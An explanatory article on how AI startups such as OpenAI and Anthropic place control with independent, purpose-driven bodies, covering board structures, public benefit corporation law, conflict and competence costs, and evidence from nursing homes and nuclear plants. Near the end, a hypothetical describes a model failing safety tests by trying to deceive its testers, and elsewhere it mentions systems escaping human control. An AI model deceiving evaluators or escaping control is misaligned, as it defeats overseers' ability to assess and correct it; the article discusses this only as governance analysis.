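# Independent, Purpose-Driven Control of AI Startups and Safety Risk

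## What is independent, purpose-driven control of an AI startup?

Independent, purpose-driven control of a company means that people with no financial stake in it hold legal power over it and have a duty to use that power for a public purpose. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence have adopted versions of this arrangement. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust with almost no claim on the company's profits can elect most of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Supporters argue that founders and investors profit from products whose harm would fall largely on other people, so someone without a financial stake should have final authority. Critics reply that outsiders understand the technology less well than the people who build it, and may block good products or approve bad ones.

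An independent controller is a person or body with formal power over a company, no financial stake in it, and a duty to a public purpose. The legal scholar Gad Weiss calls such controllers "alignment stewards" in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, and other authors call them "mission guardians". The company's insiders are its founders, executives and investors, who gain financially if it does well.

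### Who controls an ordinary startup

A corporation's board of directors chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires the managers and staff. The board also approves budgets, senior pay and any sale of the company. Directors answer to the stockholders. As Anthropic explained when it announced its trust in 2023, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so every formal pressure on a board favours the stockholders' financial interests.

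At the start, the founders usually hold all the board seats and most of the shares. They then sell shares in successive rounds to venture capital firms, which back many young companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for the failures. According to Weiss, the firm that leads a major round normally takes a board seat. After several rounds, founders and investors often appoint equal numbers of directors, plus a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept. Later, the investors may hold a majority. Each new issue of shares also dilutes the founders' votes. Investors who lack a majority protect themselves with vetoes over major decisions, such as raising a new round or paying dividends.

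The division of board seats can decide what happens to a company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes FairX, a startup that planned a futures exchange. The venture firm Hyde Park held about 15% of the shares and one of three board seats. Its director opposed selling FairX to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for almost $280 million, but the two founders on the board outvoted him. At nCino, which sells software to banks, the investor gained power instead. Insight Partners invested $29 million in 2015 in return for one seat, kept investing, and by 2018 owned more than half of the company.

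Founders and investors bargain over these rights because neither side fully trusts the other. Founders know far more about the technology, and might exaggerate its prospects or favour a friendly investor. Investors might veto a good financing offer because they want to lead the round themselves or fail to see what a new partner would bring. Board seats and vetoes let each side limit the damage the other could do to it, but people outside the company have no part in the bargain.

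AI startups usually have another powerful party involved, a large technology firm. Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on, need a great deal of computing power. Fan and Nguyen cite 2024 estimates of $78 million in computing costs to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Large technology firms can supply both the money and the computing power. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October, according to market data that Weiss cites. That figure includes what other investors put into those deals. Large technology firms can have influence without a board seat. Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI by 2024, when its only formal role on the board was as a non-voting observer.

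### Giving control to someone without a stake

In an ordinary startup, any control that the founders give up goes to the investors, but an independent controller takes some control from both groups. Anthropic justified this in terms of externalities, which are a transaction's effects on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect how a deal affects them, but the general public has no contract with an AI company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. The controller's task is to give weight to the public's interests when the company makes a decision that could harm them.

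OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise billions of dollars, and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary, and used that power in November 2023 to briefly dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, and according to Weiss the profit caps appear to have been removed or changed.

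Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later the company set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of shares with the right to elect directors but almost no economic value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how this power grows in stages, from electing one of five directors to two and finally three. It is a purpose trust, so the trustees must pursue a stated aim instead of looking after named beneficiaries. The company chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust still controls a majority of board seats under the company's 2026 filing for a stock-market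 listing.

The two designs differ in how directly the controller can act. OpenAI's original structure gave the nonprofit strong control, since its own board governed the business and could replace the managers. A body that elects directors acts indirectly. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had filled three of the five seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports the same limit in the 2026 filing. The directors the trust elects can vote to replace the chief executive as part of the board's job, but they use their own judgment and answer to the stockholders as well as the trust.

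A veto gives a controller still less power. Someone who must approve the release of a new model, or the sale of the company, can stop a bad decision but cannot launch a safety programme or pick a more cautious manager. Weiss cites the early stage of Anthropic's trust as an example, but the company and its lawyers describe only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. The weakest controllers only advise. Weiss suggests that professional firms might one day serve many startups in this way, with or without formal powers, at a lower cost than if each company built its own body.

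Whatever the form, discussions of these bodies tend to run together three separate qualities under the word "independent":

- Independence from management: the company's executives do not employ the person and cannot remove them.
- Absence of a financial stake: the person gains nothing when the company's value rises.
- Commitment to a purpose: the person has a duty to pursue a public aim.

A director can be independent of a company's management and still have a financial stake in the company, as outside directors paid in shares do. Under its earlier structure, OpenAI used "independent" for directors who held none of its equity, a definition that covers their financial interest but not their relations with the executives. People can also be committed to a purpose without being independent in either sense. Anthropic's filing describes its seven co-founders, who are to hold 50.1% of the votes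 on many matters, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Even if that is true, they are insiders because they run the company and own part of it.

The tie-breaking director of a venture-backed company is chosen jointly by founders and investors to settle disputes among people who all seek a profit, not to protect the public. This director is easily mistaken for an independent controller, being neither a founder nor an investor and perhaps well independent of management. But founders and investors can withdraw their support, and Weiss notes that some scholars doubt such directors are independent, because they often hope for further appointments from the same venture firms.

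### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company that can be formed in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate. A PBC must name at least one public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

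The PBC form legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, though they don't always need that protection. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity would cost stockholders more in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. The PBC form matters most when no such argument is available. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He says Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

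Yet the form does not require directors to choose safety. They must balance the different interests, but the statute does not fix how much weight each one receives. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. A board could therefore comply with the law whether it delayed a risky model at its investors' expense or studied the risk and released the model anyway.

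Enforcement is weaker still. The balancing rule gives directors no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public harmed by a product cannot sue them under it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue, which means $2 billion of stock in a private company worth $100 billion. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Weiss reports no Delaware case in which stockholders sued to enforce a PBC's social mission. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had added a trust because the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

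### Two sources of harm

A safety risk is the possibility that developing or releasing an AI system will harm people outside the company. Researchers often reserve "AI safety" for future catastrophes, such as humans losing control of a very capable system, and use "AI ethics" for nearer problems, such as bias and invasions of privacy. Safety risk here includes both kinds of harm, since the same board may have to decide about either, but excludes investors' financial losses.

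An AI startup's decisions can cause harm because of bad incentives or bad judgement. If executives earn a bonus for meeting a sales target, they may release a product that benefits them but leaves society worse off. This harm is a conflict cost. Well-meaning executives can also cause harm by misjudging what a product will do, which is a competence cost. A competence cost can be a missed harm, where the company releases something dangerous, or a false alarm, where it withholds something that would have done more good than harm.

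Weiss takes the terms "conflict costs" and "competence costs" from Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire, who developed them to analyse relations between shareholders and managers, and applies them to society as a whole. This is an analogy, because the law does not treat an AI company's managers as society's agents. It is still useful because it shows why removing a financial interest may not be enough. From the public's point of view, the best decision-maker is the one with the lowest combined conflict and competence costs.

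### Weiss's two tests

This reasoning leads Weiss to set two tests for an independent controller. (He asks separately whether such arrangements drive away so much capital and talent that society loses by them.)

First, the controller must have real influence. Legal rights may not provide it, because a startup depends on people and firms that can withdraw their support. Venture firms invest in instalments, and refusing to pay the next one also discourages other investors. Technology firms can withhold computing power, and a celebrated founder can threaten to leave and take employees along.

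Weiss gives a numerical example of how such pressure could move even a controller who cares only about the public. A startup has one product, and adding a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10. The startup's investor threatens to cut off funding unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. The startup is almost out of cash, so losing the funding would close it, and closure has a value to society of 0.

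| Net value without the feature | Net value with the feature | Controller's choice without pressure | Controller's choice under pressure | Loss to society from the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last case, the controller is right to give in given the alternatives, but the public gets a less safe product. Only a controller who would sacrifice a beneficial product to avoid any risk would hold out, and Weiss argues that such a person would serve society badly in other decisions. The example assumes that the investor would carry out its threat. Closing the company would destroy the investor's own stake, so a controller willing to take the chance might refuse anyway. A controller's influence therefore depends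 on which side needs the other more, and on how easily the company could find other money, computing power or staff.

Weiss's other test is that the controller must make better decisions about safety than the insiders would. Suppose that founders impose expected conflict costs of 10 and competence costs of 3 on society, for a total of 13. An outsider with conflict costs of 1 and competence costs of 8 would lower the total to 9. But if the outsider's competence costs were 15, the total would be 16, and society would be safer with the founders in charge, despite their financial interest.

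## How far do financial interests push founders towards unsafe choices?

Weiss thinks it is hardly controversial that controllers without a financial stake have at least a somewhat weaker conflict of interest than founders and investors. But the difference has to be large enough to outweigh whatever society loses because outsiders know the technology less well.

### The conflict argument

The argument has five steps:

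1. Founders, executives and investors gain when the company releases a successful product.
2. If the product causes harm, much of it falls on people outside the company.
3. Lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation make the company pay for only part of that harm.
4. Insiders will therefore release some products that cost society more than they bring it.
5. Controllers with no financial stake would hold those products back.

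Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company can release a system that will earn it $100 million and give users $40 million of benefit beyond the price they pay. The system also has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage to other people. The company has only $1 billion to compensate them, and its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their shares but not their other property.

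| $ million | Company's owners | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +100 | +100 |
| Users' benefit | 0 | +40 |
| Expected cost of an accident | −20 | −200 |
| Total | +80 | −60 |

The release is worth $80 million to the owners and costs society $60 million. Any compensation moves money from the owners to the victims, so it does not change society's total. Even careful owners who estimate the risk correctly can gain from the release, because others bear nine-tenths of the expected damage. With these figures, the owners would release the system at any accident risk below 10%, while society gains only if the risk is below 1.4%. The interests of the owners and the public therefore conflict only when the risk is between those two levels.

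Venture investors may accept even more risk than founders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, notes that these investors rely on a few large successes, which gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies. If any one company fails, they lose only a small part of what they have invested.

### When safety pays for itself

Companies bear some of the consequences of the harm they cause, which gives them a selfish reason to prevent it. Weiss adds that the lawsuits, bad publicity and regulatory enforcement that follow an unsafe product could drive away investors, customers and staff. He thinks startups may be more vulnerable than large technology firms, which have the money to survive a scandal.

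The lawsuits he cites show which harms a company is likely to pay for. In one, the plaintiffs accuse the insurer UnitedHealthcare of using an AI model that ended elderly patients' cover too early. In another, eight newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using their articles without permission to power chatbots. In both cases, the alleged victims are identifiable, can describe what they lost, and are suing companies with the money to pay. But after a disaster on the scale of the example above, the company would have only a tenth of what it owed the victims.

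Suppose a safety feature costs $30 million and would halve the 2% risk of the $10 billion accident. It would save society $100 million in expected damage, but save the owners only $10 million, so they would leave it out. Now suppose the same feature would halve a 20% risk of a smaller fault that does $500 million of damage, all of which the company must pay for. The feature would then save the owners $50 million, and they would add it without outside pressure. The owners are equally selfish in both cases, but they choose differently because they bear more of the damage in the second.

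Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, thinks making safety profitable is more promising than trying to restrain greed. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his view that the best hope for private control of AI risk is to "strike an alliance with the profit motive". This is easiest for faults that customers notice and for which courts can set damages. For rare disasters, someone would first have to make the company bear the cost, for example through insurance or a fine large enough to influence its decisions before any accident happened.

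### What the law lets founders do

OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their unusual structures partly by arguing that ordinary company law could make directors put stockholders first. Weiss considers this danger largely overstated, because directors of an ordinary corporation can usually defend spending on safety. A stockholder who sues informed directors with no conflict of interest must show that they acted in bad faith or that their decision was irrational. A startup can also ask investors to promise not to sue over certain decisions. Delaware courts have upheld such promises when they were narrow and reasonable, but no promise protects directors who deliberately breach their duty.

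Investors also have commercial reasons not to sue. Venture firms compete to invest in promising companies, and one known for suing founders would lose future deals. Weiss reports that many avoid criticising founders in public, and some hesitate even in board meetings. Disputes that reach court usually concern a new financing round or a sale of the company, where one group of shareholders can lose a definite sum to another. The effect of a delayed product on each investor's eventual return is much less certain.

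The law therefore seldom forces a founder to release an unsafe product, though many directors may believe that they have no choice. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, on whose work *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds, think that boards often misunderstand their duty to maximise shareholder value. Such a mistake can push a board towards profit as strongly as a real duty would. But, as in a PBC, directors are also free to release a risky product, so the outcome depends largely on what the people in charge want.

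### Founders' motives and profit caps

Some founders want more than money. OpenAI's founders and first funders chose a nonprofit partly to avoid being constrained by a duty to maximise profit. They turned to investors after concluding that they needed far more capital to compete. Anthropic's founders professed a commitment to safety from the start. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats both histories as evidence of mixed motives, consistent with Hart and Zingales's view that founders are rarely wholly for or against social aims.

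These motives weaken the conflict argument, but outsiders can't easily verify them, since a founder who cares about safety and one who only wants to attract idealistic staff would make the same announcements. OpenAI's history also shows how sincere founders can come to depend on people with financial aims. A founder who is indifferent to money may still take risks, either to be the first to build a powerful system or because they believe the world is safer if their company builds it before its rivals do.

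Another way to reduce a financial conflict is to shrink the stake instead of moving control. OpenAI tried this with its profit caps, hoping that investors and employees with less to gain would balance commercial aims against safety. Weiss shows that a cap can have the opposite effect. He imagines a startup with an expected value of $100 million and two shareholders, each with a stake worth $50 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by reducing the risk of lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost.

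| Cap on a shareholder's payout | Payout if the company's value falls | Payout if it rises | Expected gain or loss from the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |

A shareholder with no cap, or a very high one, would support the feature for purely selfish reasons. One with a $50 million cap would share in any fall in value but not in any rise, so they would oppose the feature unless they cared enough about the public to accept the loss. Only a very low cap would make the shareholder financially indifferent, so that even slight concern for the public would decide their choice, but few investors would put money into a company on those terms.

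Caps also do not limit profits made in other ways. A large technology firm may invest in a startup to get early access to its systems or to sell it computing power. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. He also cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Sam Altman held interests, including the fusion company Helion and the forum site Reddit. A person with interests on both sides of a deal can gain from OpenAI's growth regardless of the value of its shares.

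### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of publicly listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy such a company at a high price, planning to raise its profits by letting it pollute more. Most shareholders might prefer a clean company, but each holds too few shares to have much effect on the result, so they feel no responsibility for the pollution and accept the money. Directors who want to keep their positions can foresee this, and may adopt the dirtier, more profitable strategy before any bidder appears.

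The remedies Hart and Zingales propose take power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance by giving founders' shares extra votes or by installing a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they may have guarded against the wrong people, because both were private companies without many scattered shareholders when they designed their structures. The greater pressure came from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of the company and whose work or equipment it cannot do without.

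Equity gives employees a reason to favour riskier choices. Staff who receive only a salary tend to prefer a stable company, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed and would gain little if it succeeded. Staff with equity would receive a large share of the gains. In AI they also have less to fear from failure, because other companies are eager to hire them. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee could lose a great deal of money if a decision threatened such a sale.

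Suppliers can be in the same position. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was reportedly in computing credits, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. The chapter attributes the pressure that brought Altman back after his dismissal in 2023 to these interests, but describes this explanation as speculative. Employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of the board, and those motives would be hard to separate from their financial stake.

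Startups have little cash, so they cannot simply stop paying employees in shares. They could link the number of shares that employees receive to the company's safety record, as some large corporations link executives' pay to cutting carbon emissions. But whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay. Such awards also usually run for about three years, while a researcher's work today might contribute to a disaster decades later. Few recruits would agree to wait that long to be paid.

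Some scholars instead suggest special loans that would let a startup pay its staff and suppliers in cash. In one design, the company does not have to repay the loan if it meets its social goals. In another, a cheap loan turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. Both designs depend on lenders who will accept lower returns for the public's benefit, and according to the chapter, a startup probably could not find enough of them.

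### Would people without a stake choose better?

Removing a financial stake takes away one reason to make a harmful choice, but it doesn't supply a reason to make a good one. Tallarita accepts that directors are less likely to follow investors' wishes when investors cannot dismiss them, but asks, in a passage Weiss quotes, "are they more likely to choose what is best for society?"

Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's article for the legal website Jotwell, explains why boards serve investors fairly well even though the law gives them so much freedom. Directors and managers who neglect profit may struggle to raise capital, lose standing with future employers or face a takeover, and managers earn more when the share price rises. Boards have no comparable incentive to protect the public. Gatti thinks attempts to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals have so far had little success.

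The legal checks on controllers also protect stockholders better than they protect the public. The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust say that the company and large enough groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but would have no reason to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but unsafe product. State attorneys general oversee nonprofits such as OpenAI's parent, but Weiss cites research suggesting that this oversight is often weak.

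Independent controllers also have interests of their own. Some hope for later positions in the technology industry and may hesitate to get a reputation for obstructing it. Concern for their reputation might make others too cautious, since the public would blame a trustee who approved a disastrous product but would rarely notice one who blocked a useful one. Controllers can also favour the priorities of their own intellectual circle. The same chapter describes Anthropic's first trustees as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given much attention to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone more worried about bias or lost jobs might weigh the public's interests differently.

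Harm caused by any of these motives is a conflict cost, just like harm caused by owning shares. It is probably smaller in most cases, because a trustee's reputation or career is seldom worth as much as a founder's stake in a company valued in billions. The motives also differ between controllers, so a varied board may balance them out, whereas founders, investors and staff with equity all gain when the company's value rises. Tallarita proposes giving controllers positive reasons to pursue the public goal, through outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives tied to that goal.

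### Deaths in nursing homes

Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, argues that society should govern AI by drawing on its long experience of companies developing technologies that could both improve lives and cause massive harm. Other industries can also provide records, not yet available from AI companies, of what happened to safety at many similar sites when their owners' incentives changed.

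One such change occurred when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms typically buy a company with a lot of borrowed money and aim to sell it at a profit within a few years, which gives them strong reasons to raise its earnings quickly. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms acquired 1,674. It tracked deaths among 4.2 million patients during short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, and over the next 90 days.

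The researchers compared each nursing home before and after a private equity firm bought it with homes that no such firm had bought. But the new owners also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide any decline in care. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so differences in distance send similar patients to different owners almost at random.

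With this correction, private equity ownership raised the death rate by 11%, compared with about 2% without it. Gupta and colleagues also give the 11% figure in the version they published in 2024. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at relatively low risk. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the everyday care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. But the homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients.

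The owners could cut care without losing much income. Government programmes provide about 75% of an average home's revenue, and patients and their families often cannot judge quality or travel far to find a better home. Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, described the incentives as "misaligned" in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, because a home gains little financially from giving better care or even from keeping its patients alive. Quality declined mostly in homes that depended more than most on Medicare, as one would expect from these incentives.

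This is strong evidence that sharper financial incentives can cause deaths, though not that they always do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and that their method only partly corrects for this. Some patients did slightly better under the new owners. In one earlier study that Gupta and colleagues review, Huang and Bowblis found little decline in quality at five Ohio chains, but they did not examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not.

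The main study covered only for-profit nursing homes, so it compares stronger financial incentives with weaker ones. It does not show what happens when the people in control have no financial stake. Tradeoffs' *Private equity's impact on nursing home quality* (2021) reports that many earlier studies found worse care in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones. That comparison is closer to the question about AI companies, but for-profit and nonprofit homes may also differ in their patients, funding and location.

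### Safety at nuclear plants

Stronger financial incentives seem to have done no harm in American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities with state-regulated prices sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with utilities. The two groups had similar safety records beforehand.

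Safety improved after the transfers. An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these estimates:

| Safety measure | Change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Workers' total exposure to radiation | −25% |

Accidents and enforcement actions are rare, so the estimates for them are imprecise, but they still make even a moderate increase unlikely. The reactors also produced more electricity after the change of ownership, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

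Hausman argues that an unsafe reactor became expensive for its owner. A running reactor produces electricity for much less than the market price, so each day of a shutdown loses a lot of profit. A regulated utility could pass some of that loss on to its customers, but a company in a competitive market had to bear it. The new owners therefore had more reason to maintain their reactors well.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller improvement, which they could not distinguish from chance once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same journal. Their result weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but it isn't evidence that competition made them more dangerous.

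### What carries over to AI

The nuclear and nursing-home results are consistent if owners' choices depend on how much of the harm they pay for. A malfunctioning reactor stops earning money at once, whereas a nursing home can keep collecting most of its revenue while its care gets worse. An AI company is like the reactor owner when its product fails in ways that customers notice, because they can cancel their subscriptions. It is more like the nursing home when customers cannot detect the fault. The company may lose no sales at all if the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

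The worst accidents are the hardest to learn about from either industry. Hausman could count fires and malfunctions, but she could not measure the risk of a meltdown. In a summary of the research, she says she presumes that the smaller events rise and fall with that risk. The same presumption is less reliable for AI. A company might fix a chatbot's everyday errors because users complain about them, yet learn little about whether a much more capable system could escape human control.

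Hausman also warns that limited liability leaves plant owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and says her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down unsafe plants. The profit motive favoured safety because the regulator could make owners lose money over a safety problem before it caused an accident. Founders of an AI company that no regulator can stop have less reason to fear a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

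Her findings might not hold, either, for a plant close to shutting down permanently, whose owner has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs. This complicates Weiss's suggestion that startups short of cash have more reason than large firms to avoid a scandal. A young company with a promising future has a lot to lose. But one that will run out of money next month unless it releases a product may lose everything by waiting, so its owners may take a risk they would have refused a year earlier.

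Competition could create similar pressure even at a company with careful controllers. According to Jotwell's review, Tallarita thinks a company firmly barred from pursuing profit would attract much less capital than rivals with looser commitments. If investors funded those rivals instead, the cautious company's restraint would protect the public only from its own products. Tallarita concludes that governments will have to control the most extreme risks directly, with legal powers like those they use against nuclear proliferation.

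## What do independent controllers not know, and does it matter?

Weiss doubts that independent controllers would always judge safety risks better than the insiders, because they know less about the technology.

### Weiss's competence argument

Weiss begins with the two skills that directors need to recognise a danger. Technical skill is understanding how a system works and how it might escape control. Policy skill is understanding how the system's behaviour would affect society, including its legal and ethical consequences. A director's competence depends on how much of each skill they have and which skills the risk demands.

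Companies can recruit people with either skill. Anthropic says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In February 2026, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit included Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Weiss accepts that such people can be highly skilled, but thinks they probably could not match the founders on technical matters.

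His main reason is that founders have usually spent months or years on the problem their startup exists to solve, and an outside director with the same training has not. Directors make high-level decisions and, unless they also have a management job, stay out of the daily work. Weiss quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, as saying that his job there is "really not around day-to-day operations but governance". Venture investors have the same difficulty. They specialise in narrow industries and appoint directors who have founded companies, yet those directors rarely come to know as much about the product as its founders do.

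Founders' information advantage over outsiders should be greatest when the technology is new or complicated, and before a product exists. At that stage founders are still turning an idea into code, so outsiders have nothing to test. Weiss bases this view on research on startups, which presumes that the advantage is extreme, but he does not measure it at AI companies.

Independent controllers' lack of knowledge matters more for some risks than for others. For example, if an AI system controlled nuclear missiles and selected their targets by a method that people could not inspect, anyone could see that losing control of it would be catastrophic, so a director's policy skill would make almost no difference. Judging how likely the system is to act against its operators' instructions would be harder and would take technical skill.

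The other product chooses songs for each user based on their listening history and demographic details. Even directors with little technical skill can understand it, but its effects on society are harder to foresee. By rarely playing unfamiliar artists, it might reinforce cultural biases that extend beyond music, or make the culture less varied. Technical skill hardly helps with these questions, so the founders lose their main advantage.

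Weiss concludes from this only that founders might be the better decision-makers, despite their financial interest, where preventing harm takes a lot of technical skill.

Many decisions about AI will require both skills. For example, the developers of a chatbot that answers medical questions may know how often its answers are wrong, but the harm also depends on whether patients act on a wrong answer or check with a doctor first. A founder could estimate the error rate accurately and still badly misjudge how many people would be hurt.

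### Why founders' advice only partly helps

A controller who lacks technical skill can ask the founders for advice, or sit on a board with them. But the controller must then decide whether to believe people who profit from a release. Weiss calls this an agency problem within an agency problem, because the founders are supposed to serve the controller, who is supposed to serve the public.

A controller may block a new feature that the founders correctly say is safe, because the controller suspects that money has biased their judgement. Weiss expects such false alarms to be more common when the controller has much less technical skill than the founders or distrusts their intentions. He is much less concerned that a controller will doubt founders' warnings. Founders who say that their own product is dangerous are arguing against their financial interest, so the controller has no apparent reason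 to doubt them.

The table also covers cases where the founders are wrong or dishonest. It assumes that a distrustful controller rejects every reassurance and accepts every warning.

| Founders' advice | The truth | Distrustful controller's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | Safe | Block | False alarm |
| The product is safe | Dangerous | Block | Harm avoided |
| The product is dangerous | Dangerous | Block | Harm avoided |
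| The product is dangerous | Safe | Block | False alarm |

A trusting controller would release the product in the first two cases, avoiding the false alarm in the first but failing to prevent the harm in the second. Weiss's example covers only the first case, where distrust does damage. In the second, distrust protects the public even though the controller understands the product less well than the founders do. Whether distrust does more good than harm overall depends on how often founders give false reassurance and how much damage each kind of mistake causes.

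A controller who blocks everything does not need advice. Advice is useful only if the controller can sometimes tell good reassurance from bad, for instance by asking for evidence and understanding the answer. Even moderate technical skill could help a great deal with this, because checking an argument is often easier than producing one.

Weiss's point about warnings also depends on the founders giving them. Founders who privately doubt a product may say nothing, and the controller cannot tell whether they are silent because there is no danger.

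### Missing expertise and missing information

Weiss's account of the founders' technical advantage combines expertise with information. Expertise is general knowledge a person brings to the job, such as how engineers train and test AI systems, while information is knowledge of what has happened inside the company. A company can recruit a controller with expertise, but the controller's information depends largely on what insiders choose to report.

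Suppose a laboratory runs 40 safety tests on a new model, and the model fails three of them. The executives truthfully tell the board that it passed more than 90% of the tests, but leave out that all three failures involved attempts to deceive the testers. A professor of machine learning would recognise the problem at once from the full results, but with only the summary would perhaps know to ask which tests the model failed. A controller without expertise might receive the full results and not see why they mattered.

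Measures that make controllers more independent can leave them less informed. Weiss lists short, fixed terms among the ways to keep a controller loyal to the public, but such terms also limit how long a controller has to learn about the company. Former employees know the company well, yet their past ties may disqualify them as independent. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Boards of Banks*, found that independent bank directors were slightly less likely than other directors to have worked in banking. They suggest this could be because some experienced directors used to work for the bank or sat on the board of one of its subsidiaries.

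Stock-exchange rules can have a similar effect when they require committees made up entirely of independent directors. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* suggests that directors who spend more of their time on such committees may have fewer opportunities to question managers. These committees may also work less well if their members lack information.

Giving outsiders more power may even lead executives to tell them less. Executives lose little by mentioning a problem to a controller who can only advise, but if the controller can delay a product worth billions, they have a reason to describe the problem more gently or wait until they have fixed it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said that he had not been consistently candid with it.

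*What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2009) suggests that outside directors can still learn a lot, despite the worry that executives can withhold information from them. Ravina and Sapienza could not observe what directors knew, so they measured how well directors did when trading their own company's shares. Directors with no inside knowledge should do no better than ordinary investors who take similar risks.

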